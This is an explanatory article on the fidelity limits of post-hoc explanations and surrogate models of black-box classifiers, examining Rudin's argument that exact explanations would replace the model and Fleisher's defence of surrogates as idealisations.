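# Fidelity limits of post-hoc explanations of black-box models

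## What a post-hoc explanation is and how its fidelity is measured

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to data by a computer, that turns inputs into outputs. For example, a model might take a loan applicant's details and return a probability of default. Many models are black boxes, meaning that the people who use them or are subject to their decisions cannot follow how the model produces its outputs. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model that someone produces after training, without changing the model. Very often the account is a second model, called a surrogate, that imitates the black box and that people read in its place. A surrogate might be a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features. Its fidelity is the degree to which its outputs agree with those of the black box.

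### Why models are opaque, and who wants them explained

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic, are too complicated. The owner of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, keeps it secret. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and although it uses more than 130 factors, Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the owner published it. An explanation of COMPAS is therefore a substitute for disclosure, whereas publishing a deep network's millions of numerical settings would not help the public understand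 it.

Model builders want explanations because accuracy figures can hide faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94 per cent of unseen messages right. Its outputs depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent.

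Discrimination is another worry. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe a program that a London medical school used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The forms contained no reference to ethnicity, but the program still marked down ethnic minorities based on their surnames and places of birth.

An Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable them to understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles behind the score but need not disclose the algorithm, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose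 its algorithm*, a summary by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF. If Dun & Bradstreet claims business secrecy, an authority or a court weighs the interests on both sides.

### Building a surrogate

The basic method is to run the black box on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to them. Because the surrogate is trained on the black box's outputs rather than the correct answers, a good surrogate reproduces the black box's errors.

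Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks by the early 1990s, at first by searching for rules that a network obeyed. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* instead treated the task as a learning problem, taking advantage of the fact that a network can be run on any number of new inputs. Their 1995 paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that uses this approach to build a decision tree, which is a flow chart of tests on the input with a class at the end of each path.

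TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. Ordinary tree-growing methods have trouble choosing tests for the lower branches because few training examples reach them, so TREPAN adds artificial inputs. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the constraints set by tests higher up the path, and runs the network on the result. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and artificial, to choose each test. The algorithm expands the highest-scoring branch first, where the score is the estimated fraction of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the estimated fraction of those for which the tree and network give different outputs. Craven and Shavlik limited the tree to 15 tests so that people could still read it.

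A TREPAN tree is a global explanation because it covers every input the network can receive. A local explanation covers one decision, or the inputs close to it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) points out that this difference appears even in decision trees, where a large tree can be hard to understand as a whole although any single path through it is short enough to read.

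### LIME and its objective

Two decades after TREPAN, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates a model near one input at a time instead of imitating the whole model. It needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model, and they regarded explaining a complex model's overall behaviour in a readable way as an unsolved problem.

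To explain why the newsgroup classifier put a message under "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the message, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy to get a probability of "atheism". It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more influence to copies that closely resemble the original. The model uses a limited number of words and gives each a weight, and this list of words and weights is the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. With 5,000 altered copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest that pools the votes of 1,000 decision trees.

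Formally, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the input whose output needs explaining and $f$ is the black box. $G$ is a family of simple models, such as all linear models, and $g$ is any member of it. The function $\pi_x$ weights every other input by its closeness to $x$. The local loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on the weighted inputs. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the $g$ that minimizes the sum of the loss and the penalty.

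Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the loss as a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the altered copies. Each copy has two forms: $z$, which the black box takes as input, and $z'$, a row of ones and zeros recording which words or patches remain. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance $\sigma$ from the original has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight below 0.02, so the choice of $\sigma$ determines what counts as local. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero for a linear model with at most $K$ words and infinite for one with more. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is computationally intractable, so LIME approximates it by using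 the lasso to pick $K$ words and then least squares to set their weights.

The method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot express the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. And if the black box is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no linear model that fits it there. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing users this estimate.

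### Fidelity against accuracy

For a surrogate $g$, a black box $f$ and a set of test inputs $S$, the simplest definition of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity}(g, f; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 where the explanation and the model agree and 0 otherwise. Accuracy uses the same formula, with the true answer in place of $f(x)$. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity and accuracy on four data sets, and trained ordinary decision trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard program.

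| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

The trees that imitated a network were more accurate than the trees that learned from the data, which is a practical reason to build surrogates. The results for congressional votes show how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge. The models predict a politician's party from voting records, and because there are only two parties, one model must be right whenever the tree and the network disagree. We can therefore work out from the percentages that both were wrong on between 6 and 7 per cent of the cases, all of which count towards the tree's fidelity.

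Similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity either. On the promoter data, the tree was only three points less accurate than the network, but the two disagreed on 14.3 per cent of the cases because they made different mistakes. Comparing overall scores can therefore miss a lot of disagreement that a case-by-case count would catch. Yet researchers have mostly judged surrogates by the difference in predictive performance, according to *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019).

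When outputs are numbers, a measure of average error replaces the count. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that any way of comparing two functions can be used, including separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Separate rates are useful when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. If a bank's model rejects 95 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everybody has a fidelity of 95 per cent but is wrong about every applicant the model accepts.

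### Testing explanations that are not models

Many post-hoc explanations make no predictions of their own. Feature scores, for example, are numbers assigned to each part of the input, supposedly in proportion to its importance, and they cannot be compared directly with a probability of default. Researchers test the scores by changing the input and observing how the black box's output changes.

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.80 probability of default, and the explanation's scores rank debt and missed payments highest. The tester replaces those two values with neutral ones, and the output drops to 0.25. The drop of 0.55 is evidence that the two features matter. Subhash and colleagues list this test as comprehensiveness. The companion test, sufficiency, keeps debt and missed payments and neutralises everything else. If the output is now 0.75, close to the original, the explanation has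 left out little of importance.

Both results depend heavily on the choice of neutral value, or baseline. A debt of zero, for example, counts strongly in a borrower's favor, so it is hardly neutral, and using the average debt would give a different drop. A single score per feature also cannot represent how features act jointly. Ribeiro and colleagues found a related problem with a rival method that removed one feature at a time. On decision trees, removing a single feature often did not change the output.

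"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on models trained to be simple enough to read. Each model used at most ten features for any input, and the test measured how many of those features LIME recovered. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to the models tested, but extending the result to a network nobody can read is an extrapolation.

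Some explanations state a condition, such as "the picture contains a zebra" for a model that labels landscapes. Dasgupta and colleagues test such explanations by collecting other pictures with zebras and counting how many the model gives the same label.

### Outputs, computation and world

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The explanation "it is a wolf because there is snow" could mean more than one thing here.

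Saying that the classifier uses snow may mean only that the rule "snow, therefore wolf" yields the same outputs as the classifier. This is a claim about the function, meaning which output goes with which input, and fidelity measures it. It may also mean that the classifier detects snow on the way to its output, which is a claim about the computation, meaning the steps inside the classifier. The 60 photographs don't show whether it does, since a classifier that responded to any pale patch would give the same outputs on snowy scenes. A careless reader may also take the explanation as a claim that snow is a sign of wolves in the world, which is false. The explanation was useful because the rule was true of the classifier but false of wolves. Before seeing such explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did.

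Two programs can produce the same outputs by different steps. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one after another, while a second multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, and the two methods agree for every other upper limit, yet a description of the second program's steps would be false of the first. A complete and correct account of a program's steps, however, does determine all its outputs. Rudin argues that a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and warns that a surrogate can match nearly all of a black box's outputs while relying on completely different features.

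Inconsistent terminology blurs the distinction. Subhash and colleagues found that papers use the same word for different properties and different words for the same property, and "fidelity" is one of the terms affected. Yang and colleagues argue that surrogates lack full fidelity because they usually compute their predictions differently from the model they imitate. But the tests they review for surrogates compare only the predictions and cannot detect this difference.

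### Tested inputs and all inputs

Fidelity is always relative to a set of inputs. A surrogate is exact only if it agrees with the black box on every input the model could receive, and a perfect score on a test set does not show this. For example, a model with 30 yes-or-no features has just over a billion possible inputs, so a test on 10,000 of them covers about one in 100,000.

Sampling supports a weaker conclusion than exact agreement. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random produce no disagreement, a standard statistical bound gives 95 per cent confidence that the two models disagree on fewer than one input in a thousand. Among a billion equally likely inputs, there could still be about a million disagreements. Establishing exact agreement requires checking every input or proving agreement from the structure of the two models.

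The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that measured faithfulness depends on this distribution and may need to be measured again in each new setting. In their example, a system recognises animals, and an explanation that ignores marsupials may do well enough in North America but would fail in Australia.

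## The argument that an exact explanation would replace the model

In the workshop paper *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected that explanations of black boxes are often unreliable. In the expanded 2019 journal version, she added a much stronger claim, that such explanations must be wrong. She argued that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal the original, which would make the original unnecessary. She noted in brackets that the original would then count as interpretable. Better methods might make explanations reliable, but the 2019 claim applies to every possible method.

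### The premises and the dilemma

Rudin's reasoning takes up only a few lines and leaves several steps unstated. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model, which people read in place of the black box.
2. If the explanation gives the same output as the black box on every possible input, the two compute the same function.
3. People must be able to understand an explanation.
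4. So if an exact explanation exists, the black box's function has a form that people can understand. Anyone who has the explanation can use it for every prediction and discard the black box.
5. But the black box's function is too complicated for any human to understand, so it has no such form.
6. Therefore no explanation of the black box is exact.

The claim that an explanation is a separate model comes from Rudin's definition. Her example is the rule that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. Guidotti and colleagues similarly define explaining a black box as finding a predictor that mimics it and that people can understand. The claim that an exact explanation computes the same function as the model is true by definition. The argument doesn't directly apply to explanations that make no predictions, such as a picture with the influential regions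 highlighted. Rudin separately objects that these leave too much out, because a highlighted region shows which part of an image influences a network's output but not how the network uses it.

Even without the claim that the function is too complicated for anyone to understand, the remaining steps imply that any explanation is either wrong about at least one input or good enough to make the black box redundant. Rudin prints a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. If a deep network made the same prediction as this list for every possible defendant, a court could replace the network with the list without changing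 any predictions. If their predictions differed for some defendants, the list would be wrong about how the network treats them.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The argument is valid, so if its premises are all true, no explanation of the black box can be exact. The weak point is the claim that the function has no understandable form. Rudin defines the complicated kind of black box as a function that no human can comprehend, which makes the claim true by definition, but it is hard to know which models meet that definition. People usually call a network a black box because they cannot follow its millions of numerical settings. This shows that one way of writing the function down is unreadable, but another way may be readable. The imaginary network that agrees with the CORELS list has settings as unreadable as any other network's, yet its function can be written in four lines.

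The claim that "explanations must be wrong" is stronger than Rudin's reasoning supports. Her reasoning shows that if an exact explanation existed, it would make the original model unnecessary. To conclude that no exact explanation exists, one must also assume that the function of every black box is beyond human understanding, and Rudin gives no independent argument for this. Her remark in brackets treats any model with an exact explanation as having been interpretable all along. This is consistent, but it means that nobody can tell whether the explanation of a particular network has to be wrong without first knowing that no exact explanation exists.

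Rudin's practical advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions doesn't depend on the stronger claim. People may rely on an inexact explanation where it is wrong, while an organisation can use an exact explanation as the model.

Rudin's phrase "completely faithful to what the original model computes" could mean that an explanation matches the model's outputs or that it matches the model's internal steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these *behavioural faithfulness* and *explanatory faithfulness*, respectively. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, take Rudin to mean the steps, and present her sentence as the extreme form of a complaint that post-hoc explanations only approximate a system's actual reasoning. They do not dispute that the explanations are approximations,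 but argue that they are useful.

The numbered version uses outputs because that gives the more general result. A model's steps determine its outputs, so if no understandable explanation can match the outputs, none can describe all the steps either. The reverse doesn't hold, because a surrogate could produce all the right outputs in a different way. Such a surrogate would make the original unnecessary for prediction, but it would not "equal the original model".

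The argument's conclusion is only that an explanation is wrong about at least one input, which is as true of a surrogate that errs once in a billion inputs as of one that errs half the time. The argument also applies only to global explanations, since only a model that covers every input can replace the original. Rudin herself describes a loan model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One such rule might be "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The bank can show a refused client the single rule she meets. That rule is correct for every client who meets it, but it could not replace the model because it gives no answer for anyone else.

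There are many intermediate cases between one rule and the whole model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off among a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the share of inputs it is supposed to explain. A surrogate of the same complexity can achieve higher fidelity when it has to explain fewer inputs. The argument is therefore strongest against a short explanation of everything a complicated model does.

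### Models that are only secret

Rudin's definition of a black box also covers models that are merely secret. The argument fails for these models because people could understand their functions if they saw them.

Suppose a company sells the CORELS list as a secret product. An outsider who can query it tries all 5,084 combinations of age from 18 to 99, sex, and zero to 30 prior offences, then writes a list of rules that reproduces every answer. This explanation is exact for all those inputs, and anybody can read it. It makes the company's product redundant, as the dilemma predicts, but it is not wrong about anything.

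The two kinds of opacity, complexity and secrecy, have different consequences, but a model can have both. Rudin points out that people at least know which variables a complicated public model uses, whereas outsiders may be unable even to query a secret one. She also notes that a simple secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated.

In later work, *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) produced faithful explanations of models that stay secret. They consider a lender whose model refuses any applicant who meets at least one of its rules. The lender must explain each refusal but doesn't want competitors to copy the model. Quoting the rule that the applicant met would be faithful but would reveal a lot about the model. Their method, Faithful Defense, adds further conditions that the applicant also meets,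 chosen so that the resulting statement applies to as few people in the training data as possible, within a limit on its length.

If the rule is "income below 5,000 dollars", the lender might give a refused applicant the explanation "income below 5,000 dollars and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits this description is refused, but a competitor does not learn that older people on the same income are refused too. The lender should add that there may be other reasons for the refusal, so that the applicant doesn't think the explanation is complete. Zhong and colleagues tested the method against three strategies for copying a model and found that it protected the lender's model effectively.

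These models are proprietary, so they are black boxes under Rudin's earlier definition. She could reply that the explanations are not surrogates, because the lender can read the model and takes the explanation from its rules. That reply is fair, but in making it she would concede that secrecy alone does not make an explanation wrong.

Mentioning age raises a further difficulty because the original rule ignores age. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could split the rule into separate rules for people aged 20 or under and for older people, without changing any output, and then quote the first. This answer treats models with matching outputs as interchangeable. But Rudin objects to surrogates partly because they can match a model's outputs while using features the model does not use.

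### Bonini's paradox and Borges's map

The suspicion that a complete model helps no one is older than machine learning. John Dutton and William Starbuck wrote in 1971 that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. This is called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who published a book in 1963 on simulating how firms make decisions. "On Exactitude in Science", a one-paragraph story by Jorge Luis Borges from 1946, describes an empire whose cartographers made a map as large as the empire itself. Later generations found the map useless and let it decay.

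Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the story to machine learning. A map is useful because it summarises, so he concludes that an explanation must contain less information than the model it explains, even when people could understand the model itself.

In Borges's story, however, the exact copy is useless because it is as unwieldy as the original, whereas in Rudin's argument the exact copy is readable and makes the original useless. An exact surrogate can replace the model if people can read it, and is not an explanation if nobody can.

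A perfect copy of a model can be smaller than the model, unlike a full-scale map, which has to be as large as the empire because it has a point for every point of land. A function can have a long description and a short one that agree on every input, as with the deep network and the four-line rule list. An explanation can therefore leave out information about a network's settings without leaving out any information about its outputs. Whether a trained network has such a short description depends on the particular network, and the comparison with maps doesn't settle it.

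### Right nine times out of ten

Few people would worry about an explanation that is wrong about one input in a billion, so Rudin needs a further argument to show that imperfect explanations are dangerous. She considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one cannot trust them, and so cannot trust the black box either.

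Taken literally, the argument that no explanation can be trusted if a tenth of them are wrong sets too high a standard. People reasonably rely on a forecast that is right nine times in ten if a mistake would not do too much harm. Rudin writes of knowing "for certain" whether an explanation is correct, a standard that suits a parole hearing better than most uses of a model.

The argument also assumes that users cannot tell the bad explanations from the good ones. Anyone who can run both models on an applicant can see whether they agree about that applicant, and so can check case by case for the tenth where they disagree. This comparison does not show whether the surrogate gets the right output for the right reason, or how it would do on applicants nobody has tried.

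The last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, doesn't follow either. A bad explanation removes only one reason for trusting a model. A hospital can still find that a model is accurate by comparing its diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, however its workings have been explained. This test would not reveal some things that a correct explanation might, such as the model's use of a label printed on the X-ray, which is why Rudin wants more than accuracy figures.

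A different objection to the 90 per cent figure is more damaging. Suppose that a bank's model rejects 10 per cent of applicants, and that the surrogate is the rule "accept everyone". The surrogate has 90 per cent fidelity and mentions no feature of any applicant, so it explains nothing. All its errors fall on rejected applicants, and it is these people to whom US law gives a right to a specific explanation, as Zhong and colleagues note. For 1,000 applicants, of whom the model rejects 100, here are three imaginary surrogates with the same fidelity:

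| Surrogate | Rejections reproduced | Acceptances reproduced | Fidelity | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 50% |
| Finds half the rejections | 50 of 100 | 850 of 900 | 90% | 72% |
| Finds all the rejections | 100 of 100 | 800 of 900 | 90% | 94% |

Rudin's warning is too strict for some of these cases and too lenient for others. The surrogate in the bottom row disagrees with the model on a tenth of all applicants, but its predictions of acceptance always match the model's. The surrogate in the top row is wrong about every rejected applicant, which is much worse than one in ten. It also fails the 900 people it gets right, because telling them that the bank accepts everyone gives them no reason for their own acceptance. An overall fidelity score cannot distinguish these surrogates. The average of the two rates can, although it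 too only counts matching outputs.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) replies to Rudin that the reliability of explanations can be measured. The method turns a set of explanations into a predictor and tests how well it does the original task, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one study, the black box scored 0.917. A predictor built from the explanations of SHAP, a popular method that divides each output among the input features, scored 0.895.

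The small gap is evidence that the explanations convey most of what is useful for the task. It doesn't show that they describe the model correctly in a given case, since two predictors can score similarly and still disagree about many individuals. The predictors built from SHAP also sum a separate contribution from each feature, so describing how features interact wouldn't improve an explanation's score on this test.

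### Knowing where the surrogate fails

If the trouble is that users don't know when to rely on an explanation, telling them where it fails ought to help. How far it can help depends on the same argument that ruled out exact explanations. Let the black box $f$ and the surrogate $g$ each answer yes or no, written as 1 and 0, and let $d(x)$ be 1 for the inputs where they disagree and 0 elsewhere. Then

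$$f(x) = g(x) \oplus d(x)$$

where the symbol $\oplus$ means that the surrogate's answer is reversed wherever $d(x)$ is 1. A person who understood both the surrogate and the full description of its failures could work out every output of the black box. The two together would be an exact explanation. So if the function has no understandable form, no understandable surrogate can come with an understandable and complete account of where it goes wrong (assuming that two things a person can understand are still understandable when combined).

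A cautious warning is easier to give than a precise one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants have less than two years of credit history, and all 100 disagreements between the surrogate and the model fall within this group. The bank can tell users to ignore the surrogate for all 300. This withholds 200 explanations that would have matched the model, but the surrogate matches the model for each of the other 700 applicants, so the 90 per cent argument no longer applies to them. Coverage is lower, however, and the people who lose their explanation may be the ones who most need it.

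*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) builds such gaps into the surrogate. In its main example, the surrogate consists of boxes, each a set of ranges for certain features. An input falls into at most one box, whose ranges serve as the explanation. If an input falls into no box, the surrogate gives no explanation, and this failure triggers an update. The documentation must state when an input is not covered.

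This leaves some cases unexplained instead of wrongly explained, which is better when a wrong explanation could lead to someone being denied a loan or their freedom. But the gaps show only where the surrogate has no rule. Its rules can also be wrong, because a rule that covers the region around past cases may include untested inputs that the black box treats differently.

Even knowing exactly where a surrogate fails may not help much. The surrogate that accepts everyone is wrong about exactly the people the model rejects, so the warning "do not rely on this if you were rejected" is complete and accurate. But an applicant can use the warning only if they already know the model's decision, and the warning doesn't explain that decision. Knowing where a surrogate fails can restore trust in its outputs, but the surrogate must also be informative where it succeeds.

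### Rudin's later statements

Rudin has kept the broad definition of a black box, which she repeated in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2023). Most of her later statements about explanations are weaker than "must be wrong". In her lecture slides at Duke University, she describes most explanations as flawed or incomplete and adds that they often disagree with each other. In *Beyond the black box*, an interview published by the optics and photonics society SPIE, she calls post-hoc explanations "generally not faithful" to the model, or so incomplete that they are useless.

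In her written statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin similarly wrote that explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful, particularly in medical imaging, and that LIME and SHAP are untrustworthy. The word "often" makes the first point a claim about existing methods, which experiments can test. Her 2025 paper with Zhong and Chen describes the explanations as often unfaithful in one passage but states without qualification in another that post-hoc explanations are not faithful.

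The Senate statement also gives a different reason why the original model is unnecessary. Rudin writes that nobody needs to explain a black box if they can build an interpretable model instead, and she holds that such models are equally accurate for tabular data. The replacement only has to predict the world as well as the black box does. Its predictions can differ from the black box's for many individuals, so it need not explain the black box. This version of the argument depends on evidence about accuracy, not on whether exact explanations exist.

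She proposed a rule based on it for tabular data with uncertain outcomes. The rule would bar black boxes from decisions that deeply affect someone's life unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. At a minimum, it would cover bail and parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. It would allow exceptions where a model is 100 per cent accurate or where people can easily check the result. Those exceptions are in tension with the earlier argument that one cannot trust a black box without a trustworthy explanation, since they rest on other grounds for trust.

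Rudin repeated the point about accuracy in an April 2026 keynote at a conference of INFORMS, a society for operations research and analytics. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she said that where outcomes are uncertain, nothing justifies choosing a black box by default when interpretable models perform just as well.

In an August 2026 interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she gave more detail about where she accepts black boxes. She mentioned advertising and labelling dog pictures, where mistakes matter little, and outlining organs in medical images, where a person can correct the result. She also said that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability means for such models. This also limits the 2019 argument. Its central premise is that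 a black box's function has no form that people can understand, but nobody has yet settled what would count as an understandable form for a language model.

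## The view that inexact explanations are useful idealisations

Scientists often explain things with models that contain deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations. Economists assume that people are perfectly rational, and physicists assume that planes have no friction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that surrogates are idealised models of black boxes. Rudin treats any disagreement between a surrogate and a black box as a fault in the surrogate. Fleisher accepts that surrogates misrepresent the black box, but thinks that people can still learn from them why it made a decision.

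### The rationalisation objection

Fleisher calls the case against surrogates the "rationalization objection", because critics complain that a surrogate gives a plausible story about a decision instead of the reasons for it. He reconstructs the objection as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation consists of a model that does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. This model is imperfectly faithful, meaning that it sometimes gives different outputs from the black box.
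3. If an explanation computes a different function and is imperfectly faithful, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, post-hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The first two premises are nearly equivalent if "function" means the mapping from inputs to outputs, since two models that give different outputs for the same input compute different functions. But Fleisher elsewhere describes the first point as a difference in algorithm. On that reading, the premises are separate objections, one to the surrogate's steps and the other to its outputs.

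He accepts both. Like Rudin, he also concedes that a perfectly faithful surrogate would make the black box unnecessary, but he considers such a surrogate impossible for many deep networks. So he agrees with Rudin that a surrogate for these networks will be wrong about some inputs, and rejects only the third premise, that an explanation with these defects probably teaches people little.

Fleisher bases his argument on an account of understanding that follows the philosopher Angela Potochnik, in which someone understands why a thing happened if they grasp an explanation of it. An explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regularities in how changing one thing changes another and may have exceptions. To grasp an explanation, a person must accept this information and be able to use it. Understanding also comes in degrees. A student who learns Newton's mechanics understands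 something about why objects fall, even though general relativity is more accurate. Similarly, an applicant who learns that a slightly higher income would have secured a loan knows something about the lender's model and can act on it.

### What the ideal gas law gets wrong and what it teaches

Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to the amount of gas $n$ and its temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The model behind the law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

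$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $a$ accounts for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the space they occupy. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law.

The ideal gas law's error depends on how dense the gas is. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 24.6-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both give a pressure of about one atmosphere and differ by less than half a per cent. At the same temperature in half a litre, the ideal gas law predicts 49.3 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation 39.5, so the ideal gas law is about 25 per cent too high. The law works well at low pressure and high temperature, and anyone with a pressure gauge and a thermometer can check whether those conditions hold.

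The simpler law is easier to use, but it also has a less obvious advantage. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that physicists can derive a more accurate equation from statistical mechanics by adding correction terms indefinitely:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B(T)\,\frac{n}{V} + C(T)\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The coefficients $B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and on how the molecules interact. In a thin gas, $n/V$ is small, so the corrections almost vanish. Leaving them out shows the reader that interactions between molecules hardly affect the pressure of such a gas, which is harder to see in the full equation. This fits the philosopher Michael Strevens's *minimalist* view, on which a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the result and distorts only those that do not.

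Philosophers disagree about whether a false idealisation can itself provide understanding. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes "factivists", who think understanding requires true explanations and simplifications are only tools for reaching them, from non-factivists, who think an approximate model can provide understanding despite its errors. Both groups can accept that the ideal gas law teaches something, since a student can extract a true statement from it by including the condition that the gas is thin.

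### Fleisher's three features in a LIME explanation

A false model can also be a mistake, so Fleisher names three signs that suggest a falsehood is an idealisation: simplification, flagging and a focus on specific causal patterns. These signs are fallible and count only if the model also has the usual virtues of a good scientific model, such as successful prediction. LIME produces explanations by fitting a weighted sum of a few features to a black box's outputs near one input, and Fleisher argues that these explanations show all three signs.

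Simplification is the easiest to establish. With enough time, a person could compute a LIME model with pen and paper, which nobody could do for a deep network. But Fleisher concedes that a bad surrogate model, such as one that accepts every loan applicant, can also be simple.

Flagging means giving a quantity an obviously false value to show that it doesn't matter. The ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero. LIME sets the weights of most features to zero. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", it might grey out everything except the cat's face. Fleisher takes the grey areas to show that those parts of the picture made no important difference.

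An inexact explanation works as an idealisation only if the reader recognises the false value as deliberate and knows the reason for it. A physics student using the ideal gas law knows that molecules really do interact, but a loan applicant whose explanation doesn't mention debt cannot tell whether the lender's model doesn't use debt or LIME omitted it because of a limit on the list's length. If the user has limited LIME to ten features, an eleventh gets a weight of zero even if its influence is considerable.

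Focusing means leaving out real causes so that one pattern stands out. Fleisher's example is a model of vampire bats, which need to feed every night and give regurgitated blood to bats that have failed to find food. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists treat it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect evolution, but the modellers leave them out because their effects would hide the advantage of returning favours.

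LIME uses only inputs close to the one it explains. An enormous change in the size and number of an applicant's existing loans might reverse a loan refusal, but LIME leaves out changes that large. Fleisher argues that this helps the applicant, who is more likely to be able to make a small change in income.

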